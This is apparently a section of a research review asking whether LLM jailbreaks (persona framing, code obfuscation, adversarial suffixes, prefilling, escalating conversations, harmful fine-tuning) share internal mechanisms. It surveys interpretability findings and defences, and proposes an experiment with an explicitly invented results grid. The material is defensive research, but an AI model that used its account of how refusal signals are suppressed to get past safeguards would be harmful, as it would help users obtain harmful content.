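The best evidence that different jailbreaks work the same way inside the model comes from Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They tested 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests on four open chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Most of the jailbreaks came from Wei and colleagues, and the additions included suffixes found by search, requests in Italian, and requests split into pieces.

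For each type that worked well, they computed a jailbreak vector. They ran the same request with and without the jailbreak, recorded the activations in a middle layer at the end of the user's message, and averaged the difference over many requests:

v = average of (activation with the jailbreak − activation without it).

They then took the vector derived from one type of jailbreak and subtracted it while the model processed another type. If a role-play vector captured only role play, subtracting it should do little to stop a suffix attack.

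The test used 20 successful examples of each jailbreak type, so the success rate started at 100%. None of these examples had been used to compute that type's vector. Subtracting a jailbreak vector cut the average success rate to between 0% and 14%, depending on the vector and the model. Subtracting a random vector of the same length cut it only to between 57% and 71%, and sometimes this garbled the answer instead of causing a refusal.

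Subtracting the vectors worked across both of Wei and colleagues' categories. It also worked for suffixes, even though each string was different. The researchers built a vector from searched suffixes for three models, and subtracting it stopped every jailbreak in the test on all three. Adding a jailbreak vector instead made the models answer 27% to 93% of harmful requests, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

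The vectors were only partly aligned, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, and the activations clustered by type of jailbreak. *TERM* (2026) found a similar spread in Llama 3.1 8B while the model was writing its answer. Some families of jailbreak formed their own clusters, others overlapped with harmless requests, and no single region contained them all. That evidence is only visual, but it suggests that jailbreaks are only partly alike.

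Ball and colleagues left out encoded requests and multi-turn conversations, and they suggest that many-example attacks may work quite differently. Encoded requests are Wei and colleagues' leading example of mismatched generalization, and long contexts are the basis of the drift proposal. The models were also easy to break, with one role-play prompt working on 68% to 98% of requests, depending on the model.

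### What the jailbreaks might have in common

One possible shared mechanism is that jailbreaks make a request look less harmful to the model. To test this, Ball and colleagues computed a harmfulness vector, the difference between activations on harmful questions and on harmless rewordings. They then measured how closely activations at the end of each prompt matched this vector.

Successful jailbreaks usually reduced the match, but the size of the reduction did not predict how well they worked. A prompt that hid the request among poems caused one of the largest reductions but had one of the lower success rates. A persona prompt caused a fairly small reduction in the Qwen model but succeeded 97% of the time. The researchers conclude that hiding the harm may not be the only way to get past refusal. They suggest, in Wei and colleagues' terms, that the instruction-following objective sometimes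 outweighs the safety objective even when the model has detected the harm.

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, looked for the parts of the network involved in jailbreaks, using seven jailbreak methods and five models. They trained a classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests by their activations, and translated what it had learned into two sets of words, one associated with agreeing and one with refusing. They used these to measure how strongly each part of the network pushed the model towards either set.

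Across the methods and models, jailbreaks strengthened the parts of the model that favoured agreement and weakened those that favoured refusal. A few components in the deeper layers accounted for much of this, and their activity correlated strongly with how harmless the classifier rated the request. *Attention Slipping* (2025) also reports that an attention pattern first found with suffixes occurs with readable prompts written by an automated search and with many-example attacks.

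The consistency is less surprising because He et al. selected components by how much they contributed to words of agreement or refusal. Any jailbreak that turns a refusal into an agreement will probably change those components, whatever made it work. Their evidence is also correlational, so it doesn't establish that the components caused the answers.

### Predicting the success of an unfamiliar attack

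Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran 10,800 jailbreak attempts, using 35 methods, on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they trained probes (small classifiers that read activations) to predict from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, whether the jailbreak would succeed.

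When the test attempts came from the same methods as the training attempts, the probes' accuracy was over 80% for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then took the ten most successful methods, left one out of training each time, and tested the probe on it. Mean accuracy was typically under 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Probes transferred consistently better for a Mistral model that, according to the paper, had received no safety fine-tuning.

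Kirch and colleagues take this as evidence that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. If a single feature determined whether every jailbreak succeeded, a probe trained on nine methods should have learned it and been able to predict when the tenth would succeed.

But a probe can score well without finding what makes a jailbreak work. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median method succeeded about 4% of the time and the best about 40%. Suppose the data contained equal numbers of attempts with two such methods, and the researchers then balanced successes and failures as they did here. A probe that only recognized the method, and always predicted success for the better one, would be right about 76% of the time, but it would have learned nothing that applied to a third method. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a study of how directions for harm develop in an open model, similarly notes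 that a direction can pick up on superficial wording or structure, which makes its accuracy on familiar data misleading.

The paper's own interventions also complicate its conclusion. Kirch and colleagues used the probes to alter activations while models answered 100 harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. Pushing activations towards predicted jailbreak success nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, and pushing them the other way reduced it. Probes with a non-linear layer were more effective than linear ones. Probes that often failed to predict unfamiliar jailbreaks could therefore still change how models answered requests without one, which suggests that part of what the probes had learned was general. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features may exist in a form their probes could not detect.

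### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

Both sides of this disagreement tend to treat refusal as a single process. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) divide it into recognizing that a request is harmful and deciding to refuse it. They started from the observation that chat models refuse much less often when researchers remove the template tokens after the user's message. Because the message is unchanged, something important to refusal must happen at those tokens.

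Researchers compared activations at the last token of the user's message with activations at the last token of the chat template that follows it. At the end of the message, harmful requests that the model went on to answer still resembled harmful requests that it refused. By the end of the template, they resembled harmless requests. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. The activations therefore seem to reflect whether the request is harmful at the first position and whether the model will refuse at the second.

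Zhao and colleagues also report that the directions computed at the two positions are very different, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. Pushing activations along either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so we cannot tell from refusals alone that the directions have different functions.

To separate harmfulness from refusal, the researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm, so that the expected answer for a harmless request was "no". Pushing the model along the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "yes", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally didn't, even though the same push makes a model refuse ordinary requests. This is good evidence that a model can be inclined to refuse a request without representing it as harmful.

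Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. They used the harmfulness signal to build a detector, which caught 75% of persuasion jailbreaks on a Qwen2 model. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content, caught 17.8%. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged.

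According to a post accompanying *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. A jailbreak that hides harm may therefore need to hide different things for different requests, while one that suppresses refusal could use the same method for all of them.

### Three attacks with different internal patterns

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, used these two directions to compare three kinds of jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One gives the model a persona, another uses a second language model to rewrite the request, and the third disguises the request as code. The researchers measured both directions before the answer began and again over its first 32 tokens. The table shows the results for successful attacks on Llama. The results for Qwen were similar.

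| Attack | Harmfulness signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Active | Suppressed | Both active |
| Rewriting | Suppressed | Active | Both active |
| Code obfuscation | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both weaker |

In persona attacks, the model detects the harm but the refusal signal is missing. When the request is rewritten, the model does not detect the harm, and it answers even though the refusal signal is present. Prompts that use code look much like harmless ones on both measures. In the first two attacks, the signals return during the answer, apparently too late to stop the model, much as Zhang and colleagues found with prefilled answers.

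These measurements come from late layers, where the two directions are furthest apart. Around layer 12 of the Llama model, the directions nearly coincide, so the distinction between the attacks would be hard to see. The measurements also show only which signals were present, not whether an attack worked because a signal was missing.

### Whether the map restates the original two causes

Persona framing and code obfuscation fit Wei and colleagues' categories fairly well. Persona framing leaves harm recognition intact but suppresses refusal, as one would expect from competing objectives if another objective had outweighed safety. Code obfuscation suppresses both harm recognition and refusal, as mismatched generalization predicts. This suppression provides the evidence beyond the attack's success that the narrow reading requires.

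These findings still fit the two causes only loosely. Competing objectives could mean that the model forms a signal to refuse and another tendency outweighs it, but with persona framing the signal is already weak before the answer starts. Rewriting is harder to classify because it shows signs of both causes. The model fails to recognize the harm, which suggests mismatched generalization, but the refusal signal is active and something overrides it, which suggests competing objectives. Chua and colleagues summarize their results as showing that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but their measurements for rewriting do not support this.

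Rewriting a request could combine the two original causes. Alternatively, the refusal direction could be an incomplete measure, because a rewritten request might suppress one of the other refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. The researchers computed both directions from plain requests, so these directions could also miss harm in code if a model represents it differently.

The map also doesn't cover adversarial non-robustness. Chua and colleagues left out suffixes found by search because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed them. But that analysis did not separate refusal from harmfulness, so it can't be used to place suffixes on the two-dimensional map. Suffixes might resemble persona framing, code, or neither. This is a large gap because suffixes are the main evidence for the strongest separate cause proposed so far.

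### Training the two signals together

If jailbreaks exploit the separation between recognizing harm and refusing, training that ties the two together should reduce their success. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned both models to strengthen both signals on harmful requests. For each one, the training penalty was

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref).

Here p_harm and p_ref are the cosine similarities between the activations and the two directions, and m is their target level. If m is 0.5, p_harm is 0.6 and p_ref is 0.1, the first term is zero and the second is 0.4, so the training raises only the refusal signal. For harmless requests, the penalty rises if either signal is positive. The researchers also applied these penalties during the answer, trained the model on example refusals, and added a KL term to preserve its behaviour on harmless requests.

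The table gives attack success rates for each original model, for a version trained on the same data using only example answers, and for the version with tied signals. It includes two attacks that were not on the map, one that uses persuasion and one that hides the request in nested fiction.

| Attack | Llama, original | Llama, examples only | Llama, tied signals | Qwen, original | Qwen, examples only | Qwen, tied signals |
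|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 15.7% | 14.0% |
| Persuasion | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 27.5% | 4.0% |
| Nested fiction | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Code obfuscation | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 50.5% | 34.0% |

Tying the signals made all four attacks less successful, but the success rate of code obfuscation fell by less than a fifth on each model. Against rewriting, it worked about as well as training on examples alone. Its clearer advantage was that the models refused fewer harmless requests. On one test, the Llama model wrongly refused 3.5% of prompts, compared with 10.9% for the original model and 23.9% for the version trained on examples alone. Some of the difference may come from the KL term, which the version trained on examples alone lacked.

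Adding preference optimization cut the success rate of every attack on Llama to 0% except code obfuscation, which fell to 6%. On Qwen, the same addition cut code obfuscation from 34% to 19% but raised rewriting from 14% to 35% and persuasion from 4% to 27%. If all these attacks worked through one mechanism and the training simply made it harder to exploit, their success rates should have moved in the same direction.

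Chua and colleagues suggest that code obfuscation resisted the training because its activations are nearly at right angles to both directions, which leaves the training with almost nothing to strengthen. This doesn't follow from their formula. When an activation is at right angles to a direction, the cosine is zero, the penalty applies in full, and the cosine is most sensitive to changes in the angle. A simpler explanation would be that the training data contained few harmful requests disguised as code, which would make the remaining weakness another case of mismatched generalization.

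The training helped a much larger model more, cutting the success rate of code obfuscation from 68.8% to 24.2% in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Larger models may detect more of the harm in code, though this is only one comparison and the researchers did not test that explanation. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to break the protection.

"Tied" overstates what the penalty does, because the penalty adds two separate terms and a model can satisfy both without making refusal depend on recognizing harm. The two directions did become more alike in the trained layers, which suggests some connection. But the result mainly shows that strengthening both signals helps against several attacks, which could be true even if those attacks work for different reasons.

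### Whether the routes meet before the answer

Jailbreaks could have different causes and still affect refusal at the same place. An unusual format might stop the model from detecting harm, a persona might weaken the link between harm and refusal, and a suffix might crowd out the request. In all three cases, the refusal signal would be too weak at the template tokens just before the answer. This would explain why Ball and colleagues' vectors transferred between such different attacks, and it fits the finding that suffixes have most of their effect at those tokens.

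The most detailed test of this idea concerns role play. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. The difference between the average activations of the two groups measures how strongly a model distinguishes them. If r is that difference for plain requests and δ is the difference under role play, the score is

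(δ · r) / (r · r).

A score of 1 means role play left the distinction between harmful and harmless requests intact along its original direction, and 0 means the distinction disappeared along that direction. When role play succeeded, the score in late layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that start the answer. When the model still refused, the score at those tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. The model distinguished harmful from harmless requests at first, but much of the difference was gone by the time it began to answer.

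Chowdhury and colleagues also changed the activations at the starting tokens. Restoring the missing difference brought refusal back in up to 100% of cases, depending on the layer and the role-play prompt. That figure is probably too high, because they computed the change and tested it on the same requests. A later experiment on separate requests found that different components of Llama 3.1 8B responded to different parts of the prompt. For the fictional scenario, resetting three attention heads (units that each carry information between tokens) in layer 15 cut harmful answers by 56 percentage points. For the instructions at the end, resetting a feed-forward module in layer 10 had the largest effect, cutting harmful answers by 33 points. Even a single role-play prompt seems to affect the start of the answer through more than one route, though the researchers did not trace either route in full.

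Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, look for a separate explanation of each successful jailbreak and reject the idea that one explanation covers them all. Their method compares a jailbreak with the plain request that the model refused. It copies small pieces of the plain request's activations into the jailbreak, one at a time, until the first token of the answer changes back to a refusal. In the Llama model this took about six changes on average, whereas two earlier methods usually failed even with 20.

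In early layers, the changes that mattered most were at the words of the request. In middle layers, they shifted towards the template tokens and punctuation, though some tokens within the request still mattered. This is roughly what one would expect if varied early effects came together before the answer, but the first token of the answer is an imperfect sign of refusal.

*Knowing without Acting* (2026) disabled the attention heads that produce refusal and then amplified the signal for harm by up to 20 times, but refusal did not return. Recognition of harm therefore seems to affect refusal only through those heads, so an attack that blocked them could succeed even if the model had clearly detected the harm.

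A single late bottleneck, just before the answer, plausibly explains many role-play and suffix attacks, but not every jailbreak. Rewritten requests succeed even though the refusal signal is still active at that point. Prefilling leaves the user's message unchanged, so the refusal signal before the answer should be as strong as for a plain request, and the attack must take effect afterwards.

### A shared endpoint and a shared cause

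Jailbreaks could have different causes even if they all weakened the same signal at the same tokens. A jailbreak vector could also transfer between attacks that have only this weakening in common. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for refusal and the second for the style of the prompt. A plain harmful request has the activation (5, 0), a role-play jailbreak changes it to (1, 2), and a suffix changes it to (1, −2). Subtracting the plain request's activation gives a role-play vector of (−4, 2) and a suffix vector of (−4, −2). Their cosine similarity is 0.6, at the top of the usual range that Ball and colleagues found.

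Subtracting the suffix vector from the role-play activation gives (5, 4). This moves the style further from that of a plain request, but it restores refusal to 5, so the model refuses. The vector works because both attacks weakened refusal. It would work just as well if one attack had exploited a competing instruction and the other a gap in the safety data.

Subtracting a jailbreak vector may make a model more likely to refuse any request, without undoing anything specific to the jailbreak. When Chowdhury and colleagues shifted activations to cancel the effect of a fictional scenario, Gemma's refusal rate on harmless requests rose by 87 percentage points and Llama's by 34. Ball and colleagues used only harmful requests in their main test, so it could not distinguish between reversing the jailbreak's specific effect and making the model more likely to refuse anything.

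Inferring one cause from one endpoint would also merge the two original categories, because the vectors transferred between attacks that Wei and colleagues assigned to competing objectives and attacks they assigned to mismatched generalization. Anyone who used this inference to rule out a third cause would therefore have to give up the distinction between the first two.

The failure of probes to transfer between types of jailbreak does not prove separate causes either. The probes of Kirch and colleagues read the last token of the prompt, about where a shared signal should appear, so their poor results are some evidence against a single bottleneck. But a probe learns whatever best separates the successes and failures in its training data, and the jailbreak method may have separated them more easily than a weak refusal signal did. A fairer test would fix the refusal direction in advance, using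 only plain requests, and check whether it predicted success for every type of jailbreak. If it did, the attacks would have a common endpoint. To find out whether they also had a common cause, researchers would still need to change earlier factors, such as the safety data or the competing instruction, and see which attacks stopped working.

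## Whether a repair for one cause also fixes the others

If two proposed causes are the same, a repair designed for one should also stop the attacks attributed to the other. Developers have tested several repairs against more than one kind of attack, so this can be checked. The table lists what each proposal predicts. Proponents rarely state every prediction, so some entries are inferences from the proposed mechanism.

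| Cause | Ability the model needs | Effect of scale | Effect of longer context | Transfer between models | Repair that should work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Following instructions and continuing text | The conflict remains | None, unless the added text strengthens the rival objective | Good if training objectives are similar | Strengthening safety relative to the rival objective |
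| Mismatched generalization | Reading the unfamiliar input | New attacks work as new abilities appear | Only where safety data lacks long contexts | Good if models share abilities and gaps | Adding the missing inputs to safety data |
| Adversarial non-robustness | None in particular | No clear prediction | None | Uneven, because a search fits one network | Training against newly searched inputs |
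| Shallow safety training | Continuing text coherently | No clear prediction | None, though position in the answer matters | Good if both models have shallow training | Recovery training |
| In-context drift | Learning from the context | Larger models may drift faster | Success rises with harmful context | Good if both models learn well from context | Training that stops harmful context from raising compliance |
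| Weight-space removal | Producing the harmful content | No clear prediction | None | Poor for one particular edit, good for the method | Constrained fine-tuning, or never teaching the ability |

### How a repair can mislead

Suppose that training a model against adversarial suffixes found by search also stopped role-play attacks. Both attacks might exploit the same weakness, or the training might only have strengthened a late step in refusal that both attacks affect.

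A repair can also work by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. If a model began to refuse a random half of the requests it used to answer, an attack that had worked 60% of the time would work 30% of the time, and one that had worked 20% of the time would work 10% of the time. All the attacks would then seem to share a cause. The model would also refuse half of the harmless requests it used to answer, so researchers can't rule out this explanation unless they count those refusals.

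Failed repairs are also inconclusive, because the training may have been too narrow. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a study of defences for downloadable models, describes a method that trains a model to keep refusing while a simulated attacker deletes its refusal direction at the most damaging layer. Variants of that deletion still got past the defence 49% to 68% of the time, but it seems unlikely that each variant has its own cause.

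### Training against altered activations

Adversarial training needs a supply of successful attacks. Finding them by searching for prompts is slow, and no search can cover them all. Latent adversarial training skips the prompt and alters the model's activations directly. In the general form given by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, the altered activation is

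h′ = h + λ · ε / ‖ε‖,

where h is the original activation, ε is the direction of the change and λ sets its size. Training alternates between two steps. The first finds a change that makes the model answer a harmful request, and the second adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite the change.

Chen and colleagues argue that earlier versions were too narrow because they either pushed the model towards one fixed harmful answer or removed a single refusal direction. Their version learns several changes at an early layer and measures the average shift each one causes at a later layer. It then maximizes the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix of these shifts. If two shifts have length 1, the nuclear norm is about 1.41 when they point the same way and 2 when they are at right angles. The method therefore favours changes that are strong and different from one another.

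Chen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using seven attacks that included suffixes found by search, automated rewriting, translation and requests disguised as code. They report that the models resisted jailbreaks better without excessively refusing harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

This kind of training is a poor way to separate the candidates because it targets none of them. A change to the activations could imitate a suffix, a persona or an unfamiliar format. The seven attacks also include no prefilled answers, escalating conversations or changes to the weights, so the results don't separate non-robustness from the original two causes and provide little evidence about the rest. The argument for variety is more informative, because training against one direction should have been enough if all jailbreaks pushed activations the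 same way. Code obfuscation resisted Chua and colleagues' training on two directions, which also suggests that one direction isn't enough.

### Disrupting harmful representations

Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues compared with data filtering, can also defend against jailbreaks. According to *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), it fine-tunes a model until its activations on harmful inputs are at right angles to those of the original model. The aim is to make the model unable to continue with harmful content, whatever prompt led to it.

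*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that the effectiveness of circuit breaking depends on the type of attack, which should hardly matter if the method works as intended. Earlier work had found that circuit breaking cut the success of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8% on average. The new study ran 20 automated conversations for each of ten harmful goals against a Llama 3 model with circuit breaking. The attacker started each conversation with harmless questions and escalated gradually. Automated scorers counted 54.2% of the conversations as successful attacks, only slightly fewer than for the original model. That figure is uncertain because the scorers sometimes disagreed with the researchers about what counted as success, but the researchers reproduced five of the successes by hand.

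The two percentages come from different studies with different requests and judges. *SoK* makes the comparison within one study, using 13 attacks on two models. The table gives the relative reduction in success for seven of these attacks, so 100% means that circuit breaking stopped the attack completely.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search for a compliant opening | 90% | 90% |
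| Persuasion | 96% | 68% |
| Translation into other languages | 78% | 86% |
| Cipher | 100% | 60% |
| Request split into pieces | 97% | 23% |
| Request presented as code | 29% | 80% |
| Escalating conversation | 24% | 63% |

On Llama, circuit breaking seems to affect escalating conversations differently from most single-turn attacks, which would favour in-context drift as a distinct cause. On Mistral, however, the success rate of escalating conversations fell by about as much as those of persuasion and ciphers, and splitting the request was the most resistant attack. If the pattern reflected the causes of the attacks, it should be more similar across the two models. The reductions for attacks that seldom worked before circuit breaking, such as the cipher on Llama, are also based on few successes.

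Escalating conversations are longer than single prompts, and the attacker also adapts to each reply. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports that pushing activations along the refusal direction worked reasonably well against an attacker who kept refining a single prompt, but not against escalating conversations. Adaptation alone therefore doesn't explain why the conversations are harder to stop.

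The same study also found a repair that worked on both. It used adapters, which change a model's behaviour while it runs. The best kind raised the rate at which the model resisted escalating conversations by about 30 percentage points, more than three times the improvement from the refusal direction. So the failure of one repair on long conversations may have more to do with the repair than with the attack. *SoK* suggests a simpler explanation, that safety data consists mostly of short, single-turn exchanges, which would make the difficulty a case of mismatched generalization.

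Circuit breaking is little help with the remaining pairs, because on Llama it had similar effects on attacks that fit different causes. It reduced the success of persuasion, which fits competing objectives, about as much as that of the search for a compliant opening, which fits shallow training or non-robustness. These results also don't make clear how many more requests a model wrongly refuses after circuit breaking, because *SoK* measured the loss of usefulness by accuracy on maths and logic, which dropped slightly.

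### Checking the answer as it unfolds

Another type of repair has the model judge harm explicitly and update that judgement as it answers. *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (Li and Kim, 2025) argues that ordinary safety training leaves this judgement implicit, so other objectives dilute it. On this account, shallow safety training is a result of competing objectives.

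Li and Kim's method adds a special token used only to classify the text as harmful or harmless. The model can attend to this token as it writes. If the classification changes to harmful and stays harmful for several steps, the system inserts the beginning of a refusal and the model continues from it. Li and Kim trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model this way and compared it with two versions that lacked the token. One was trained on the same example answers, and the other also had preference optimization on additional data. The table shows attack success rates.

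| Attack | Examples only | Examples and preference optimization | Explicit signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 92.7% | 12.1% | 0.4% |
| Searched suffix | 41.0% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| Automated readable prompt | 13.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Nested fiction | 38.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Repeated sampling | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The explicit signal nearly stopped all five attacks, but preference optimization without the signal also reduced all five and did slightly better against nested fiction, so the result is not strong evidence for a single cause. Li and Kim measured safety only by attack success and did not count wrongly refused requests. Half of their 29,600 training examples were harmful requests with refusals, so a general increase in refusal could account for part of the improvement. The experiment does not favor shallow training, non-robustness or either of the original two causes over the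 others.

Zhang and colleagues tested a similar check without retraining the model. They inserted the template tokens at regular intervals and ran a small classifier on the activations there, stopping the answer if it detected harm. On Gemma 2, this cut the average success rate of four attacks, one using suffixes and three using readable prompts, from over 50% to 2%. It also caught nearly every harmful prefill. Recovery training on the same model had helped with prefilling but not with one of the readable attacks, so the results of the two repairs support opposite conclusions about whether those attacks share a cause.

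Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 on harmful answers, and the classifier still stopped about 90% of prefilled answers. Removing safety behaviour through the weights has a different cause from a jailbreak prompt, but the same repair works on both because both produce harmful text, which the classifier can recognize however it was produced. A check on the output is therefore valuable to a developer, but it can't be used to tell the causes apart.

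Recovery training is a more specific repair, which makes it a more informative test. Fine-tuning the recovery-trained Gemma model on harmless instructions for only 50 steps cut its refusal rate after a 100-token prefill from 90% to 10%. Deeper safety training evidently doesn't make refusal survive further fine-tuning, so shallow training and weight-space removal appear to be separate causes.

The classifier seems to add few wrongful refusals. It flagged 0.4% of a set of harmless prompts containing alarming words. That figure excludes refusals by the original model, which already refused 14.0% of those prompts.

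### Reasoning about safety before answering

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This gives them a chance to decode a disguised request or notice a manipulation, and developers can train them to use it. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to do this. A grading model rewards reasoning that identifies the harm, a response with no harmful content, agreement between the reasoning and the answer, and useful advice alongside the refusal.

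The main tests of wrongful refusal used a 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The table compares that model with versions trained using Sun and colleagues' method and three earlier methods. The harmful requests include plain requests and jailbreaks, and the harmless requests resemble harmful ones.

| Version | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmless requests wrongly refused |
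|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.7% | 4.7% |
| SafeChain | 59.3% | 2.0% |
| STAR-1 | 94.3% | 35.0% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 97.1% | 64.7% |
| SAVeR², no harmless training data | 99.0% | 47.7% |
| SAVeR², with harmless training data | 96.1% | 22.3% |

Every version that became much safer also refused many more harmless requests, but caution can't explain all of the improvement. The original model gave unsafe responses to 48.3% of harmful requests. If training had only made it refuse requests at random, enough to match the last row's 22.3% refusal rate on harmless requests, the unsafe share would have fallen to about 39%. It fell to about 4%. A model that had learned to refuse anything alarming would do better than random refusal, so caution may still explain some of the remaining gap.

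Sun and colleagues also found that a trained model resisted searched suffixes 96% of the time and two automated rewriting methods 98% of the time each. Three other safety-trained reasoning models resisted suffixes 84% to 89% of the time. The comparison omits the original model, so it doesn't show how much resistance the training added.

The training changed the model's predictions throughout its responses to harmful prompts, and much less on general tasks, so it counts as deep safety training by Qi and colleagues' measure. It also came with strong resistance to suffixes, so this result does not separate shallow training from non-robustness as causes of jailbreaks.

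Reasoning may not have been responsible. When Sun and colleagues removed the reward for reasoning about safety, the share of jailbreaks resisted in one test fell from 98.4% to 89.6%. When they removed the reward for harmless content instead, it fell to 66.4%. Penalizing harmful output seems to have mattered more than teaching the model to analyse the request.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model trained to reason about safety rules, resisted some attacks much better than others. In *SoK*, ciphers succeeded against it 0.5% of the time, and searching for a compliant opening never succeeded. Escalating conversations still worked 53% of the time, and an attack that hides the request inside an apparently harmless task worked 68.5% of the time. If reasoning were the only difference between o1-mini and other models, these results would be evidence that drift is a separate cause from unfamiliar formats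 and forced openings. But OpenAI also used filtered training data and extensive adversarial testing, and either could have produced the same pattern.

Comparisons between models can't isolate the effect of reasoning time. Researchers would have to repeat each attack on the same model with different amounts of time. More time should help against a cipher if the model uses it to decode the request and recognize the harm, but it should help less against a suffix that keeps crowding out the request while the model reasons.

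The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used extra computation to have Gemma 2 judge at intervals whether its own answer was harmful. When its answer was prefilled with 500 tokens of harmful text, the model refused 95% to 99% of requests with this self-check and almost none without it. The self-check also flagged 20.6% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words. The refusals show that extra computation can compensate for shallow training, but like the classifier, the self-check responds to harmful text whatever its cause.

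### Weak tests and strong-looking defences

All of these comparisons depend on the assumption that a low attack success rate means the repair has removed a weakness. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that it often doesn't. In research on image classifiers, later evaluations broke most of the new defences that lacked mathematical guarantees, often with standard attacks that already existed when the defences appeared. Many of those defences had only made it harder for attackers to find the altered images that still fooled the network.

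Robustness is harder to test in language models than in image classifiers. An attacker with no limits can always fool an image classifier by replacing the picture, so if a defence appears to survive such an attack, the test is faulty. Language models have no equivalent check, because automated attacks often fail even against undefended models. In February 2025, Schwinn and colleagues pointed out that human attackers still outperformed automated methods, and concluded that the tests then in use probably overestimated robustness. Attacks have improved since, but many of the defences described here were tested against the same older attacks.

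Li and Kim's result for suffixes may be an example. They attribute the 0.0% success rate to the special token, whose changing state disrupts the signal that the search follows. A search can fail for this reason even when many working suffixes exist. *Fool's Gold* cites a clearer case involving changes to the weights. One defence plants a decoy so that an attacker who tries to delete the refusal direction deletes the decoy instead. When the attacker re-estimated the direction with the defence in mind, the attack's success rate rose to 65%.

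Weak tests of a repair can mislead about causes. If the repair merely disrupts the suffix search, suffixes will seem to have a different cause from the readable attacks that still work, whereas a repair that disrupts every automated attack will make them all seem to have the same cause. Tests of causes therefore need attackers who know about the repair and adapt to it, as much as security tests do.

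### An experiment that would decide more

The existing studies use different models, data, attacks and judges, and most test one repair. A factorial experiment would vary the repairs separately and in combination while keeping everything else the same. Researchers would safety-train one base model on data they know in full, apply one repair for each candidate cause, and test every version with every family of attack.

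Testing all combinations of six repairs would take 64 models. Testing only the unrepaired model, the six single repairs and the 15 pairs would take 22, or 66 if each is trained three times. Repeated runs matter because Chang and colleagues found that models trained on identical data can fail on different prompts. Their study used 150 small models, so this scale is realistic.

Each repaired model should wrongly refuse the same share of harmless requests, say 5%. Researchers could train several versions of each repaired model, varying the strength of the repair and the amount of harmless data, and keep the version closest to that rate. They would also train a control model on the same number of extra examples, all ordinary refusals, to measure the effect of additional safety training alone. Attackers would have the same budget for adapting their attacks to each model.

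The grid below shows invented results. For simplicity, every attack succeeds 60% of the time on the unrepaired model. All but the last attack use a prompt or prefill and leave the model's weights unchanged. The last fine-tunes the model on harmful examples and then makes a harmful request directly.

| Repair | Role play | Encoded request | New suffix | Prefilling | Many examples | Harmful fine-tuning |
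|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| More ordinary refusals | 54% | 56% | 57% | 57% | 56% | 59% |
| Stronger safety objective | 12% | 51% | 50% | 22% | 20% | 56% |
| Wider range of formats | 52% | 10% | 53% | 53% | 50% | 58% |
| Training on searched suffixes | 53% | 54% | 12% | 52% | 55% | 58% |
| Recovery training | 50% | 53% | 24% | 5% | 52% | 55% |
| Refusals in long conversations | 53% | 52% | 56% | 51% | 8% | 57% |
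| Constrained fine-tuning | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 14% |

A repair's row is meaningful only if the repair works on its own target. The row for recovery training, for example, would mean nothing if the training had left prefilling at 50%. Each row should then be compared with the row for ordinary refusals. With 300 requests per cell, differences of less than about eight points could easily be chance.

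In this grid, strengthening the safety objective greatly reduces role play, prefilling and many-example attacks, but recovery training and refusals in long conversations do not stop role play. Shallow training and in-context drift would then look like special cases of competing objectives, each with its own narrower repair. Two causes would be the same only if the repair for each also worked against the attacks that exploit the other.

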